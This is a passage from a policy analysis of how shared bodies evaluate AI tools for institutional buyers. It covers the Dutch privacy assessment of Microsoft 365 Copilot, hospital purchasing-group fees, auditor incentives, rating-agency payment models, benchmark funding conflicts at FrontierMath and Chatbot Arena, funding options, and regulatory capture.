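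Three of the risks concerned data about how people used Copilot. Microsoft did not document exactly what it collected, and its replies to access requests were incomplete and hard to understand. It could also keep this data for as long as a user remained a customer, plus 180 days, which could be more than ten years for a long-serving civil servant.

The fourth risk was that Copilot would produce false or incomplete information about people and that users wouldn't notice. In a later test reported by PPC Land, a trade news site, the consultants asked Copilot about international data transfers. It suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles but gave the same source for all of them, which was one of ten articles stored in the test folder. A hurried reader who clicked on one reference would have found a real article and might have trusted the rest.

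Microsoft had been relaxed about such errors. Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025) quotes a company blog post that said Copilot was sometimes right and at other times "usefully wrong". A wrong figure in a first draft may do no harm if the writer knows the subject, but a false statement about a student seems much less likely to be useful.

Other public bodies used the assessment too. The information security service for Dutch municipalities summarized the findings in a note for local officials (IBD, 2025). The DPIA said not to use Copilot until Microsoft acted, but the service limited this advice to processing personal data, because a town could safely ask Copilot to write a few lines about a local event. A town's privacy officer could make this sensible distinction without repeating any of the technical work.

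### What Microsoft changed

Aleš Holeček, a chief technology officer at Microsoft, answered in a letter to SLM that set a deadline of April 4, 2025. Belghmidi reproduces the letter in *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*. De Ranitz, the head of Microsoft's Dutch public-sector business, later wrote in *Microsoft Update* that the company had finished the work early, "in a manner that will benefit all our commercial customers".

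A new assessment in September 2025, Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025), reports two medium risks and nine low ones. SURF no longer advised against using Copilot, but recommended restraint.

| High risk in December 2024 | Microsoft's response | Rating in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete, confusing replies to access requests | Explained the empty fields and promised a reading guide | Low |
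| Little documentation of the data it collected | Published more detail | Low |
| Data about use kept for ten years or more | Set a limit of 18 months, with exceptions for security and legal needs | Medium |
| False or incomplete information about people | Added a filter and promised changes to the interface | Medium |

The first three rows concern data handling. The retention limit is the most concrete gain, because it cuts the retention period in the civil servant's case from ten and a half years to one and a half. The improvements in the first two rows are mostly explanations, which help an organization understand what Microsoft does but don't necessarily reduce how much data it collects. During their tests, the consultants counted 208 types of usage event that Copilot reported to Microsoft.

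Only the last row concerns how the assistant behaves. The new Workplace Harms filter is meant to stop Copilot from judging employees from their workplace communications. A manager who asks it to pick the least motivated member of a team from the team's emails should get no answer. The filter could protect a lot of people, but the Dutch may not be responsible for it. According to Kimmijser (2026), in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, Microsoft says it introduced the filter in dialogue with works councils around the world, which represent employees.

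The interface changes are easier to trace to the assessment. The consultants had complained that Copilot's chatty design encouraged misplaced trust, and Microsoft promised to add "friction" that would prompt users to check its answers. The details were confidential, and Microsoft had not introduced the changes by September. When SURF and SLM reassessed Copilot in May 2026, they still rated false information about people and the 18-month retention period as medium risks.

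### What Microsoft did not concede

Holeček's letter was much firmer on data handling than on accuracy. Microsoft committed to "implement" a retention policy, but on false information it promised only to "discuss" an industry standard and "investigate" ways for customers to assess Copilot's output themselves. The first DPIA had criticized Microsoft for describing the answers as increasingly reliable without showing customers its measurements. In its follow-up, Microsoft pointed to its certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI, but that certification doesn't measure how often Copilot gets facts about students wrong.

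As of September 2025, customers could not turn off or adjust Copilot's Workplace Harms filter or its older filter for harmful content. Microsoft had published only four sentences about the purpose of the newer filter. The assessors worried that filtering might block subjects that are controversial elsewhere in the world but not in Europe. If a filter blocked a history lecturer's question about a massacre, for example, the lecturer would have no setting to change.

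The consultants still thought Microsoft's 18-month retention period was too long. Google told Nas and Terra that it keeps most comparable data for up to 180 days, and diagnostic information usually for 30 to 63 days. The two companies' data are not identical, but the comparison makes it doubtful that Microsoft needs to keep everything three times as long.

The talks also did not stop Microsoft from changing other terms. In May 2026 it cut from six months to 30 days the notice it gives customers before a new AI subcontractor can handle their data, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026). The change is in Microsoft's standard contract, and the Dutch bodies may have negotiated better terms. A small American customer on the standard terms would have lost five months' notice.

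Microsoft is satisfied with the outcome. Kimmijser wrote that Copilot can be used in line with EU privacy law and that the 2026 reassessment confirmed that public bodies could deploy it responsibly. In the company's view, Copilot supports users and does not make decisions for them, so users should review what it writes, and employers should make sure their staff understand that it is generative AI. Microsoft considers keeping data for 18 months consistent with the legal duty to keep it no longer than necessary.

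The argument about users is partly fair, because no vendor can promise that a language model will never make a mistake, and a professor who pastes an unchecked answer into a reference letter shares the blame. But users can't judge how much checking is enough without knowing the error rate, and Microsoft is in the best position to measure it.

Kimmijser also called Copilot the only AI product in the Netherlands to have gone through a full DPIA. Whether that is still true depends on what counts as full, because in September 2025 the same consultancy published a DPIA of EduGenAI, SURF's own service for using several AI models, and listed 12 risks. SURF was still developing the service at the time, and the consultancy could not yet test its accuracy, according to Privacy Company's *New DPIA on EduGenAI* (2025). EduGenAI gives SURF's members an alternative to Copilot, which should strengthen their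 position. It also gives SURF an interest in how Copilot compares, so it helps that outside consultants do the testing and that anyone can read the results.

### Why Microsoft moved

The sequence of events suggests that the Dutch assessment led Microsoft to make these changes, though it might have made them anyway. SLM Rijk wrote in December 2024 that it had contacted Microsoft repeatedly and suggested specific solutions, but Microsoft had made no concrete commitments and had agreed only to further talks, starting in January. After the assessment came out, Microsoft made written commitments with a deadline. Other European customers and regulators may have been pressing for the same changes, so the Dutch bodies may not deserve all the credit.

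The public advice mattered to Microsoft. Holeček wrote that the aim was to let SLM "advise positively to its constituents", and that Microsoft expected SLM to amend the DPIA in return. SURF had similarly offered to withdraw its negative advice if Microsoft dealt with the four high risks. The change in advice was also useful for sales. Wortell, which sells Microsoft services, told customers that "the red flag is gone".

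SURF's members were free to disregard its advice, but following it was easy because Copilot was a new, paid addition to software they already had. A university could decline it and keep using Word. Buyers generally have the most leverage before they buy, and the schools that already depended on Google Workspace had much less until the regulator got involved.

It is unclear how many institutions held back. The University of Twente seems to have done so, at least officially. According to *Eerste UT’ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI* (Kuipers, 2026), it planned to start its first official pilot, for 250 employees, in late September 2026, a year after SURF softened its advice. Henk Swaters, the university's chief information security officer, said it was going ahead partly because of the thorough assessment and partly because of strong demand from staff, many of whom had already been using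 AI that the university didn't provide.

The threat to refuse Copilot may be getting weaker. Swaters said that expanding Twente's own AI model to serve the whole university would be too expensive. Rotterdam University of Applied Sciences first offered Copilot because it came with the Microsoft 365 package, its IT director explained in van Gameren's *Ik vraag dit voor een vriend* (2026). In June 2026, Dutch IT Channel's *UWV test Microsoft AI* reported that the Dutch employee benefits agency had replaced a European assistant, Mistral's Le Chat, with Microsoft's Copilot Chat. The minister responsible called it a temporary and strictly limited pilot. These are only three cases, and some involve simpler versions of Copilot, but they suggest that an institution with Microsoft software will often find Microsoft's AI the easiest choice.

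### What would remain without the law

Privacy law helped at almost every stage. It obliged members to assess Copilot, gave the consultants a right to request data, and set a standard that Microsoft had to meet. It also made refusal more credible, because a university that used a product with known high privacy risks could itself have to answer to the regulator. In the Google case, the regulator's warning meant that schools might have had to leave, however inconvenient that was.

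Microsoft also conceded more where the law was more specific. EU law gives people a specific right to see their data and requires companies to explain what they collect, and Microsoft did enough on both points to reduce the risks to low. The law also requires personal data to be accurate, but it is much less clear what this means for a program that predicts text, and Microsoft offered discussions on this point. Cost could explain the difference equally well, because publishing documentation is far cheaper than making a language model reliable. A shared body should expect the smallest concessions when the law is vague and the fix is expensive.

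An American group of school districts could still copy much of the method. It could intercept traffic from its own test accounts, publish what it found and advise members to wait. Embarrassing findings might lead Microsoft to improve its documentation or keep data for less time, especially if few members had bought the product yet. But if districts had no duty to assess the product and no regulator backed the group, Microsoft would know that busy districts could ignore the advice.

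The Dutch assessments cover only part of what a deployer needs to know. The accuracy rule applies only to personal data, so it doesn't cover a wrong figure in a school budget. SLM began a wider study of how Copilot might affect fundamental rights, but stopped because the method was poorly suited to general-purpose AI.

Members also have work to do, because the nine low risks are low only if each institution follows the recommended measures. These include writing a policy on generative AI, monitoring the quality of its output and blocking Copilot's access to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Blocking Bing stops data from going to a service that Microsoft uses for its own commercial purposes, but IBD warns that it also makes Copilot's answers less accurate, because they rely on older information. Copilot can also bring up sensitive files that an organization has forgotten to restrict. Microsoft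 sells tools for labeling such files, but most municipalities hadn't used them because labeling takes so long. SURF has asked institutions to send it copies of complaints about false personal data, which could reveal problems that no single institution would notice.

### Whether the state buyer did the work

SLM probably deserves a large share of the credit. It had been negotiating with Microsoft over privacy since at least 2018, more than five years before SURF set up its compliance team. Holeček addressed the commitment letter to SLM and mentioned the Dutch government's plans for Copilot, but not SURF or its members. SLM also negotiated with Google in parallel with the schools in 2021 and commissioned the later check. In July 2026 Techzine's *Google Cloud krijgt DPIA-goedkeuring en mag in publieke sector gebruikt worden* reported that Google Cloud had been cleared for central government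 after another SLM assessment.

However, the education bodies also took the initiative. Two universities commissioned the original Google assessment, and SURF and SIVON asked the regulator for the advice that led to its warning. They also represented the many primary schools that used Workspace, which Google would not have wanted to lose as customers.

SURF has since had some success with AFAS, a smaller Dutch software company. In July 2026 Dutch IT Channel's *AFAS past HRM-software aan na kritisch privacyonderzoek SURF* reported that AFAS was changing its personnel and payroll system after SURF found 14 high privacy risks in it. SLM does not appear to have taken part. AFAS has far more to lose from unhappy Dutch universities than Microsoft does, so this case is closer to what a group of small buyers could expect to achieve by itself. Privacy law applied here too, so the case is not evidence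 of what such a group could achieve without that law.

For American school districts, the nearest equivalent to SLM would be a state government willing to negotiate alongside them. Districts can also benefit from the Dutch work without joining anything. SURF's assessments are public, and if Microsoft applied the changes to all commercial customers, as it said, a district in New Mexico that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot already has the 18-month limit. SURF also invites foreign organizations to follow an assessment as it develops, design tests with it, or run the whole DPIA jointly.

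## Who pays the evaluator

Dutch public bodies paid for the assessments of Copilot, so Microsoft could not threaten to withhold the money. Other evaluators depend more on the companies they judge. GPOs get most of their income from vendor fees, and the best-known public ranking of AI models now earns money from the companies it ranks. The obvious first step in checking the fourth premise, that a shared body stays loyal to its members, is to look at where the body's income comes from.

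A *conflict of interest* is a stake that gives an evaluator reason to depart from its duty to members, whether or not it does so. A judge whose brother is the defendant has a conflict even if the verdict is fair. Outsiders can often see the stake but rarely whether it changed the result. If an evaluator takes a vendor's money and scores the vendor's product at 92 percent, readers can't tell whether an unpaid evaluator would have given it 92 or 85. The most useful studies therefore compare evaluators under two payment systems, or have someone else repeat the measurement.

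### The fees that fund hospital purchasing groups

Vendors pay GPOs a percentage of sales, which GPOs call an *administrative fee*. These fees would be illegal without an exemption, because the Anti-Kickback Statute of 1972 forbids paying anyone to bring about purchases that federal health programs such as Medicare may pay for. Congress exempted GPO fees in 1986 because it expected the groups to win discounts for hospitals.

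To qualify for the exemption, a GPO must have a written agreement with each customer that either caps fees at 3 percent or states the most each vendor will pay. It must also tell each customer every year how much it received from each vendor on that customer's purchases. The federal health department can demand these figures too, but its inspectors told GAO in 2012 that they had not routinely done so.

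In 2014 GAO published questionnaire answers from the five largest national group purchasing organizations (GPOs) about their income. In 2012 hospitals and other customers bought $130.7 billion of goods and services through the five groups, which collected about $2.3 billion in fees from vendors. Administrative fees made up about 92 percent of the average group's revenue, and membership fees 3.3 percent. The most common fee was 3 percent, but two groups reported maximums of 9.9 and 11.12 percent, both on products sold under the GPO's own brand.

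The GPOs passed nearly 70 percent of the money on to their customers or owners, though the share varied from 37.6 to 100 percent. They kept about $700 million, or roughly half a percent of the purchases. At that rate, a hospital that bought $10 million a year through a GPO could have paid it about $54,000 directly instead. Some hospitals already pay for a similar service. A subsidiary of one large GPO charged $50,000 a year for access to a system for comparing prices and negotiating with vendors, and reported 600 hospital users in its first year. Several GPOs objected that this example did not show that subscriptions could support the whole industry. Small hospitals would probably find subscriptions hardest to afford.

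Critics of the fees say that a group paid a percentage of sales has a reason to want high prices. Defenders answer that unhappy hospitals can move to another GPO. A simple calculation supports the defenders. If a GPO earns 2 percent on $10 million of sales and gets the price down by 10 percent, its members save $1 million, while it loses $20,000 in fees, or $6,000 if it passes 70 percent of its fees on. Losing a hospital that spends $10 million a year would cost the GPO ten times as much. But the risk of losing hospitals keeps prices down only if hospitals notice a bad price and can easily leave. One hospital told GAO that changing GPOs was expensive. There are also only three national groups to choose from now.

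GAO found only one study with data on whether the fees affect prices. It was apparently an earlier version of Litan and colleagues' auction study, which device makers had helped to fund. That version concluded that ending the exemption would make bidding more competitive and lower prices.

The incentives are worse for evaluation than for price. Suppose the 60 hospitals that spend $3 million a year on a note-taking tool asked their GPO to choose between two vendors, one paying a 3 percent fee and the other 1 percent. The GPO would earn $90,000 a year by recommending one and $30,000 by recommending the other. If it advised the hospitals to buy neither, it would earn nothing. A purchasing manager can compare the GPO's price with a rival's, but would struggle to notice that the GPO had described a mediocre error rate too favorably.

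### A model in which the fees do no harm

*The Impact of Group Purchasing Organizations on Healthcare-Product Supply Chains* (Hu, Schwarz and Uhan, 2011) argues that the fees may not cost hospitals anything. Purdue University paid for the research, so neither side of the dispute funded it. In the paper's model, a hospital can buy a product through a GPO, directly from the manufacturer, or from another supplier at a fixed price. The hospital also pays to arrange a contract, but pays less if it contracts through the GPO.

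Write *q* for the number of units the hospital needs, *p* for the other supplier's price, *D* for the cost of arranging a direct contract and *G* for the cost of arranging one through the GPO. If the GPO charges a price that leaves the hospital just willing to use it, that price is

*p* + (*D* − *G*)/*q*.

The hospital's total cost is then *pq* + *D*, the same as if it had used the other supplier. The fee does not appear in either formula.

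For example, a hospital needs 1,000 boxes of gloves, which another supplier sells for $10 a box. Hu and colleagues cite estimates that a hospital spends $3,116 to arrange a direct contract and $1,749 to arrange one through a GPO. These estimates came from a GPO, and nobody outside it could confirm them. The GPO can charge up to $11.37 a box before buying directly becomes cheaper for the hospital. At that price, the hospital spends $13,116 in total with either contract. If the fee rises from 1 to 3 percent, the manufacturer earns less and the GPO earns more, but the hospital's cost stays the same.

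This could also explain the higher GPO prices in GAO's 2002 study. Smaller hospitals benefit even more. When the GPO sets its price to suit the hospital that needs 1,000 boxes, one that needs only 500 saves about $680 compared with buying elsewhere.

The other supplier's price limits what the GPO can charge, and these results depend heavily on the model's assumption that the fees don't change that price. Manufacturers complain that the fees force them to raise prices for everyone, including customers outside GPOs. If the fees pushed the other supplier's price up by 2 percent, to $10.20, the first hospital would pay $200 more in total.

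The model also assumes that each hospital buys a fixed quantity whatever the price. If hospitals bought fewer gloves as the price rose, the GPO might earn more by charging less than the maximum, and its best price could then depend on the fee. The model further assumes that everyone knows everyone else's costs, but real purchasing managers often don't know what nearby hospitals pay.

Hu and colleagues proved that the fee leaves total cost unchanged for two hospitals of different sizes and for any number of identical hospitals. In both cases, the discount grows steadily with the size of the order. They found similar results by computer in some other cases, but they call the general result a conjecture.

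The model gives good reason to doubt that a fee on sales must raise hospitals' costs. But it has little bearing on evaluation, because it covers a single product and begins after the GPO has chosen the manufacturer. It therefore leaves out any influence a fee could have on that choice.

### Auditors and polluting factories in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that payment affects an evaluator's honesty comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 its most polluting factories have had to submit an environmental audit each year from an auditor they hire and pay. As safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But many audits cost less than taking the pollution readings would have, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them.

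Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's regulator for two years. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
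- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, compared with the 24,000 rupees that factories under the old rules paid on average.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

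Rechecks at a sample of factories under the old rules showed that about 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Suspiciously many reported readings also fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a reading falsely. Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest cut it most.

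Some firms audited factories under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules. The same people with the same training changed their reporting when their pay and supervision changed, so the improvement didn't come simply from the new rules attracting more honest auditors.

The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the pool, the random assignment, the rechecks or the higher pay. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. A factory could still bribe an auditor who received a flat fee if nobody repeated the readings, and rechecks would do less good if factories could still choose lenient auditors. The researchers also found some evidence, though not from the randomized comparison, that paying for accuracy helped further in the second year.

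A shared body for AI buyers could adopt most of this package by assigning testers to products at random, paying them a flat fee, and having someone else repeat a fifth of the work. For the 600-draft check of a note-taking tool, the second tester would reread 120 drafts, which would take 20 hours and cost about $3,000 at $150 an hour. Rechecks work best where there is a clear right answer, such as whether a note left out an allergy, and would be less decisive for a chatbot's tone.

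The drop in pollution may be harder to reproduce. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity, and reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. A hospital group can only advise its members to stop buying.

### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors once paid to read these ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974, when it also began charging issuers.

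Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P switched, and rose to match them afterwards. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Because Moody's was rating the same bonds, a general improvement in the economy can't easily explain the change.

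S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, such as those likely to bring higher fees. That pattern suggests bias, but a company that hires a rating agency may also tell it more, according to *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014). The study found that after the switch, agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults than those paid by investors, and predicted them sooner. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits, so some of the optimism seems to have been justified.

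Both effects could have happened at once. An agency might learn useful facts from a paying client and still resolve doubtful cases in the client's favor. A shared evaluation body faces the same trade-off, because a vendor that pays for a test may be more willing to share its internal records. It is safer to secure access through the contract and get the money from someone other than the vendor. European banks already do roughly this in their pooled audits.

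Taking money from users does not remove every conflict of interest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarizes research that found the paying client's position in a bond biased its rating. An investor who already owns a bond would like it to have a high rating. Similarly, a hospital that has just spent $50,000 on a tool and trained its doctors would rather not hear that it made a mistake. The research also found that scrutiny by well-informed investors reduced the bias, which is an argument for letting outsiders see how a shared body tests.

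### AI evaluators and the companies they rate

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians to test AI models. OpenAI had funded the work, but the public learned this only when the company announced a record score for its o3 model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

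Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see both the problems and the solutions. As a further safeguard, Epoch was preparing a *holdout* of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not get. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

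Epoch AI admitted that it had not communicated clearly enough. It needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement publicly, but the contract did not stop it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, which many of them didn't know. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part. It defended the arrangement by saying that good tests are expensive to build and that it had approached several other possible funders first.

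OpenAI had the answers to most of the test, so the o3 score was weaker evidence than it looked, though this doesn't prove that the score was inflated. The holdout helps, but with only 50 problems it can expose only a large advantage. If a model could solve 25 percent of such problems, its holdout score could still be about 12 points higher or lower by chance.

Epoch AI still does paid work for model makers. Its *Funders* lists 2026 projects for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI. Epoch says that it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners and that it discloses industry sponsorship. Its recent work gives some reason to believe this. OpenAI's newest model did much worse than Anthropic's on Epoch's own office tasks, a result that a paying customer is unlikely to have wanted.

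Most of Epoch's money comes from donations, which create a different kind of dependence. One donor, Coefficient Giving, has provided about $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The $48 million is roughly 95 percent of the donations for which Epoch gives a figure. Coefficient Giving doesn't sell AI models, so relying on it is healthier than relying on OpenAI's fees, but Epoch would be in serious trouble if this donor stopped giving. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio.

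The other case is Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site turns millions of these votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied about two million of these comparisons, involving 243 models. They found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and then published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

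Picking the best of many scores makes a model look better even if all the versions are equally good. If a company enters 27 identical copies and each score has a margin of error of 20 points, the highest-scoring copy will, on average, score about 20 points above its true level. Singh and colleagues tested this with two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

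Large companies also received more of the visitors' questions and votes, which can help them train models to do well on the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about 20 percent of this data, while 83 models that anyone can download received about 30 percent in total.

LMArena, which ran the site, rejected much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that LMArena had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It notes that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error, and argues that the effect of lucky selection fades as visitors cast new votes on the published model. LMArena calculated that a company that tested 50 versions would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

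LMArena is right that fresh votes correct for luck, and the critics' simulations don't settle how large the effect is. Their paper puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. But new votes can't remove an advantage that comes from real differences between versions. If one of 27 versions flatters visitors more than the others, it may keep winning votes without being more accurate. LMArena considers it good that the site helps companies find their best model, but the version that visitors like best may not be the best one for writing a hospital's notes.

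Many of the critics had a stake too, because they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, as the paper acknowledges. LMArena says it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, two to three times as many as it did for OpenAI or xAI. It also promised some changes, such as marking a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in if its developer has tested more than 10 versions at once.

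Money probably wasn't the original cause of the problem, since the site began as a university project and launched its first paid product only after the study appeared. Singh and colleagues suggest that the problem grew out of a series of concessions to large providers. A ranking of the best models needs those providers to take part, which gives them influence even if they pay nothing.

Model makers now also pay Arena, the company formerly called LMArena. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported in June that it was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year by selling evaluations to model makers and other businesses. Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew, in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. This conflict of interest is much larger than Epoch's, though neither report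 presents evidence that it has changed a ranking.

### Five ways to fund a shared body

Suppose a shared body needs $300,000 to evaluate the note-taking tools on the market. It could raise the money in several ways, each with its own weakness.

| Source of money | One way to raise $300,000 | What could bias the evaluator | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member dues | $5,000 from each of 60 hospitals | Members may want the tools they already own to pass | Fix the method and passing score before testing |
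| Vendor fees paid into a blind pool | $30,000 from each of 10 vendors | The body needs vendors to keep entering | Make entry a condition of bidding for members' business |
| Public grants | One grant from a state or federal agency | Officials may favor tools they have promoted, or cut the budget | Grants that last several years |
| Philanthropy | One or two donors | The donor may have its own views about AI, or lose interest | A limit on any one donor's share |
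| A levy on contracts | 1 percent of $30 million in sales | More AI purchases bring in more money | Charge the levy on all software, not only AI |

A *blind pool* is a common fund that pays testers without telling them whose money they are receiving. Every vendor pays before testing begins, the fee is the same whether its product passes or fails, and an administrator who has no part in the scoring pays the testers. This is close to the system in Gujarat, except that the researchers there raised the money themselves, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the audited companies fund the pool. Vendors might jointly threaten to stop paying if the tests became too strict, so it is important that they can't bid without paying. A flat $30,000 fee could also keep out a small company with an excellent product, which the body could avoid by basing fees on sales.

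A levy may resemble a GPO's administrative fee, but its rate is the same for every product, so the body gains nothing by recommending one vendor over another. It still gains if members buy more, but spreading the levy over all their software would make that incentive very small. The 60 hospitals could not raise enough from note-taking tools alone, because 1 percent of the $3 million they spend is only $30,000. A state cooperative contract with thousands of buyers could more easily raise enough.

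Public grants suit work that benefits everyone, such as writing a test that any hospital can use. They are a poor way to pay for monitoring that must continue every year, because a body that loses its grant may have to stop just as a new version of the AI system comes out. Donations have the same weakness, but foundations can often decide faster than governments, so their money is useful for getting started.

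Dues are probably the best way to fund the regular work, because the members who pay them also use the results. Dues also create a milder bias than vendor funding does. A hospital may be embarrassed to learn that its tool makes mistakes, but its patients and doctors are still better off if it finds out. A body could add a levy to the dues, and would be wise to set aside money for rechecks, whatever the source of that money.

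### Why hospitals might let others pay

Dues have a practical problem that economists call *free-riding*. Suppose the $300,000 evaluation saves each hospital $20,000 by steering it away from a bad tool. Each of the 60 members pays $5,000 and comes out $15,000 ahead. But if the body publishes its results, a hospital that doesn't join can read them for free and come out $20,000 ahead.

One departure does little harm, because the other 59 hospitals would pay only about $85 more each. But every hospital can make the same calculation:

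| Hospitals that pay | Cost to each | Gain to each payer | Gain to each hospital that doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $5,000 | $15,000 | – |
| 40 | $7,500 | $12,500 | $20,000 |
| 20 | $15,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| 15 | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |

With fewer than 15 payers, the evaluation would cost each of them more than it is worth to them, so it would probably not happen. All 60 hospitals would then go without an evaluation they would gladly have paid for together.

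The body could share its results only with members. This would give hospitals a reason to join, but it would waste much of the benefit, because letting another hospital read a finished report costs almost nothing. If 500 other hospitals would each gain even $2,000 from the report, secrecy would cost them $1 million to protect a $300,000 budget. Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from checking whether the body had been fair.

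Another option is to collect pledges and start work only when enough hospitals have signed. If the body requires 50 pledges of $6,000, a hospital that expects exactly 49 others to sign has a strong reason to sign too, but one that expects 50 others to sign can stay out and the project would still go ahead. Requiring all 60 hospitals to sign would prevent this, but a single refusal would stop the project.

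A better compromise is to publish the method and the overall scores, and to give members services that a report can't replace. These could include results from similar hospitals, scripted recordings for testing their own installation, a record of the contract terms that vendors have accepted, and alerts when a new version performs worse. Suppose the public report is worth $12,000 to a hospital, the services are worth another $8,000, and dues are $5,000. A member gains $15,000 after paying its dues, while a hospital that stays out gains $12,000. A hospital gains by joining as long as the services are worth more to it than the dues.

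SURF keeps its members even though anyone can read its assessments, probably because a university that left to avoid paying for them would lose SURF's other IT services. An American body might therefore collect money more easily if it were part of an organization that hospitals or school districts already belong to, such as a state hospital association or a regional education agency. Flat dues would still be hard on the smallest members. The body could raise the same $300,000 by charging ten large hospitals $15,000 each and fifty small ones $3,000 each. But half of its money would then come from the ten large hospitals, and it would have to keep them from having that much influence over which tests it runs.

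## Capture, and the abandoned plan for health AI assurance labs

Money is only one source of influence over an evaluator. A vendor that pays nothing can still sit on the committee that writes the tests, and ten large hospitals can dominate fifty small ones even if all sixty pay the same dues. Scholars call it *capture* when an interested party steadily turns a body away from the members it exists to serve.

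### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler made the idea of capture famous in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that industries usually obtain the regulations that govern them and that these work mainly for their benefit. A licensing rule may protect the public from bad plumbers, for example, but it also protects existing plumbers from new competitors. A few companies that each gain a lot from a rule will work hard to get it, while the cost to each member of the public is so small that hardly anyone finds the rule worth fighting.

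Groups of small buyers have the same problem. Say 60 hospitals bring the vendor of their note-taking tool $5.4 million in margin, and a bad tool costs each hospital $20,000. The vendor can afford to send someone to every meeting about how to test such tools, while a 25-bed hospital may struggle to spare a nurse for one meeting.

Stigler's theory makes capture easy to suspect, because almost every rule benefits somebody. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, proposes a stricter standard. Under its definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest. To prove capture, a critic has to say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it in the industry's favor. The critic also has to show that the industry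 wanted this and did something that could plausibly have caused it. For a shared evaluation body, the members' interest takes the place of the public interest.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation, from strong capture, where it would be better off with none. An evaluation body that went easy on one vendor's privacy terms but caught dangerous errors might still be worth its dues.

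Suppose a shared body fails to warn its members about a tool that often leaves out allergies. The failure is capture only if the vendor worked to weaken the tests and the body kept giving way. If the head of testing owns shares in the vendor, that is a conflict of interest, even if the shares had no effect on the result. If the testers miscounted, they were incompetent. If the body ran out of money halfway through the tests, the project failed.

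This standard protects honest organizations from loose accusations, but it will miss some real cases, because people seldom write down that they intend to corrupt a committee, and sometimes they don't intend to. In the same book, James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share an industry's outlook because they like and respect the people who work in it. Members therefore shouldn't wait for proof of capture before they deal with a conflict of interest.

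A vendor can gain control most directly through a vote on the board or a seat on a technical committee. But a body with no vendors on its board may still depend on them for expertise, because the people who know most about how a note-taking tool fails often work for the company that makes it. Large members can also crowd out small ones. If ten university hospitals supply the analysts and the data, the body may spend its year on tools for transplant surgery, which a rural hospital never performs. Politicians can press a body to drop a test that embarrasses a program they have promoted, or attack the body because their opponents supported it. Carpenter and Moss wrote about capture by industry, so their definition has to be broadened somewhat to cover large members and politicians.

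### How companies took over two safety decisions

The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) describes how one company used a technical committee against a competitor. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) was a nonprofit with more than 90,000 members, and volunteers from industry did much of its work. Its boiler code was officially advisory, but 46 states had adopted it. The code required a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low, because the boiler could otherwise explode.

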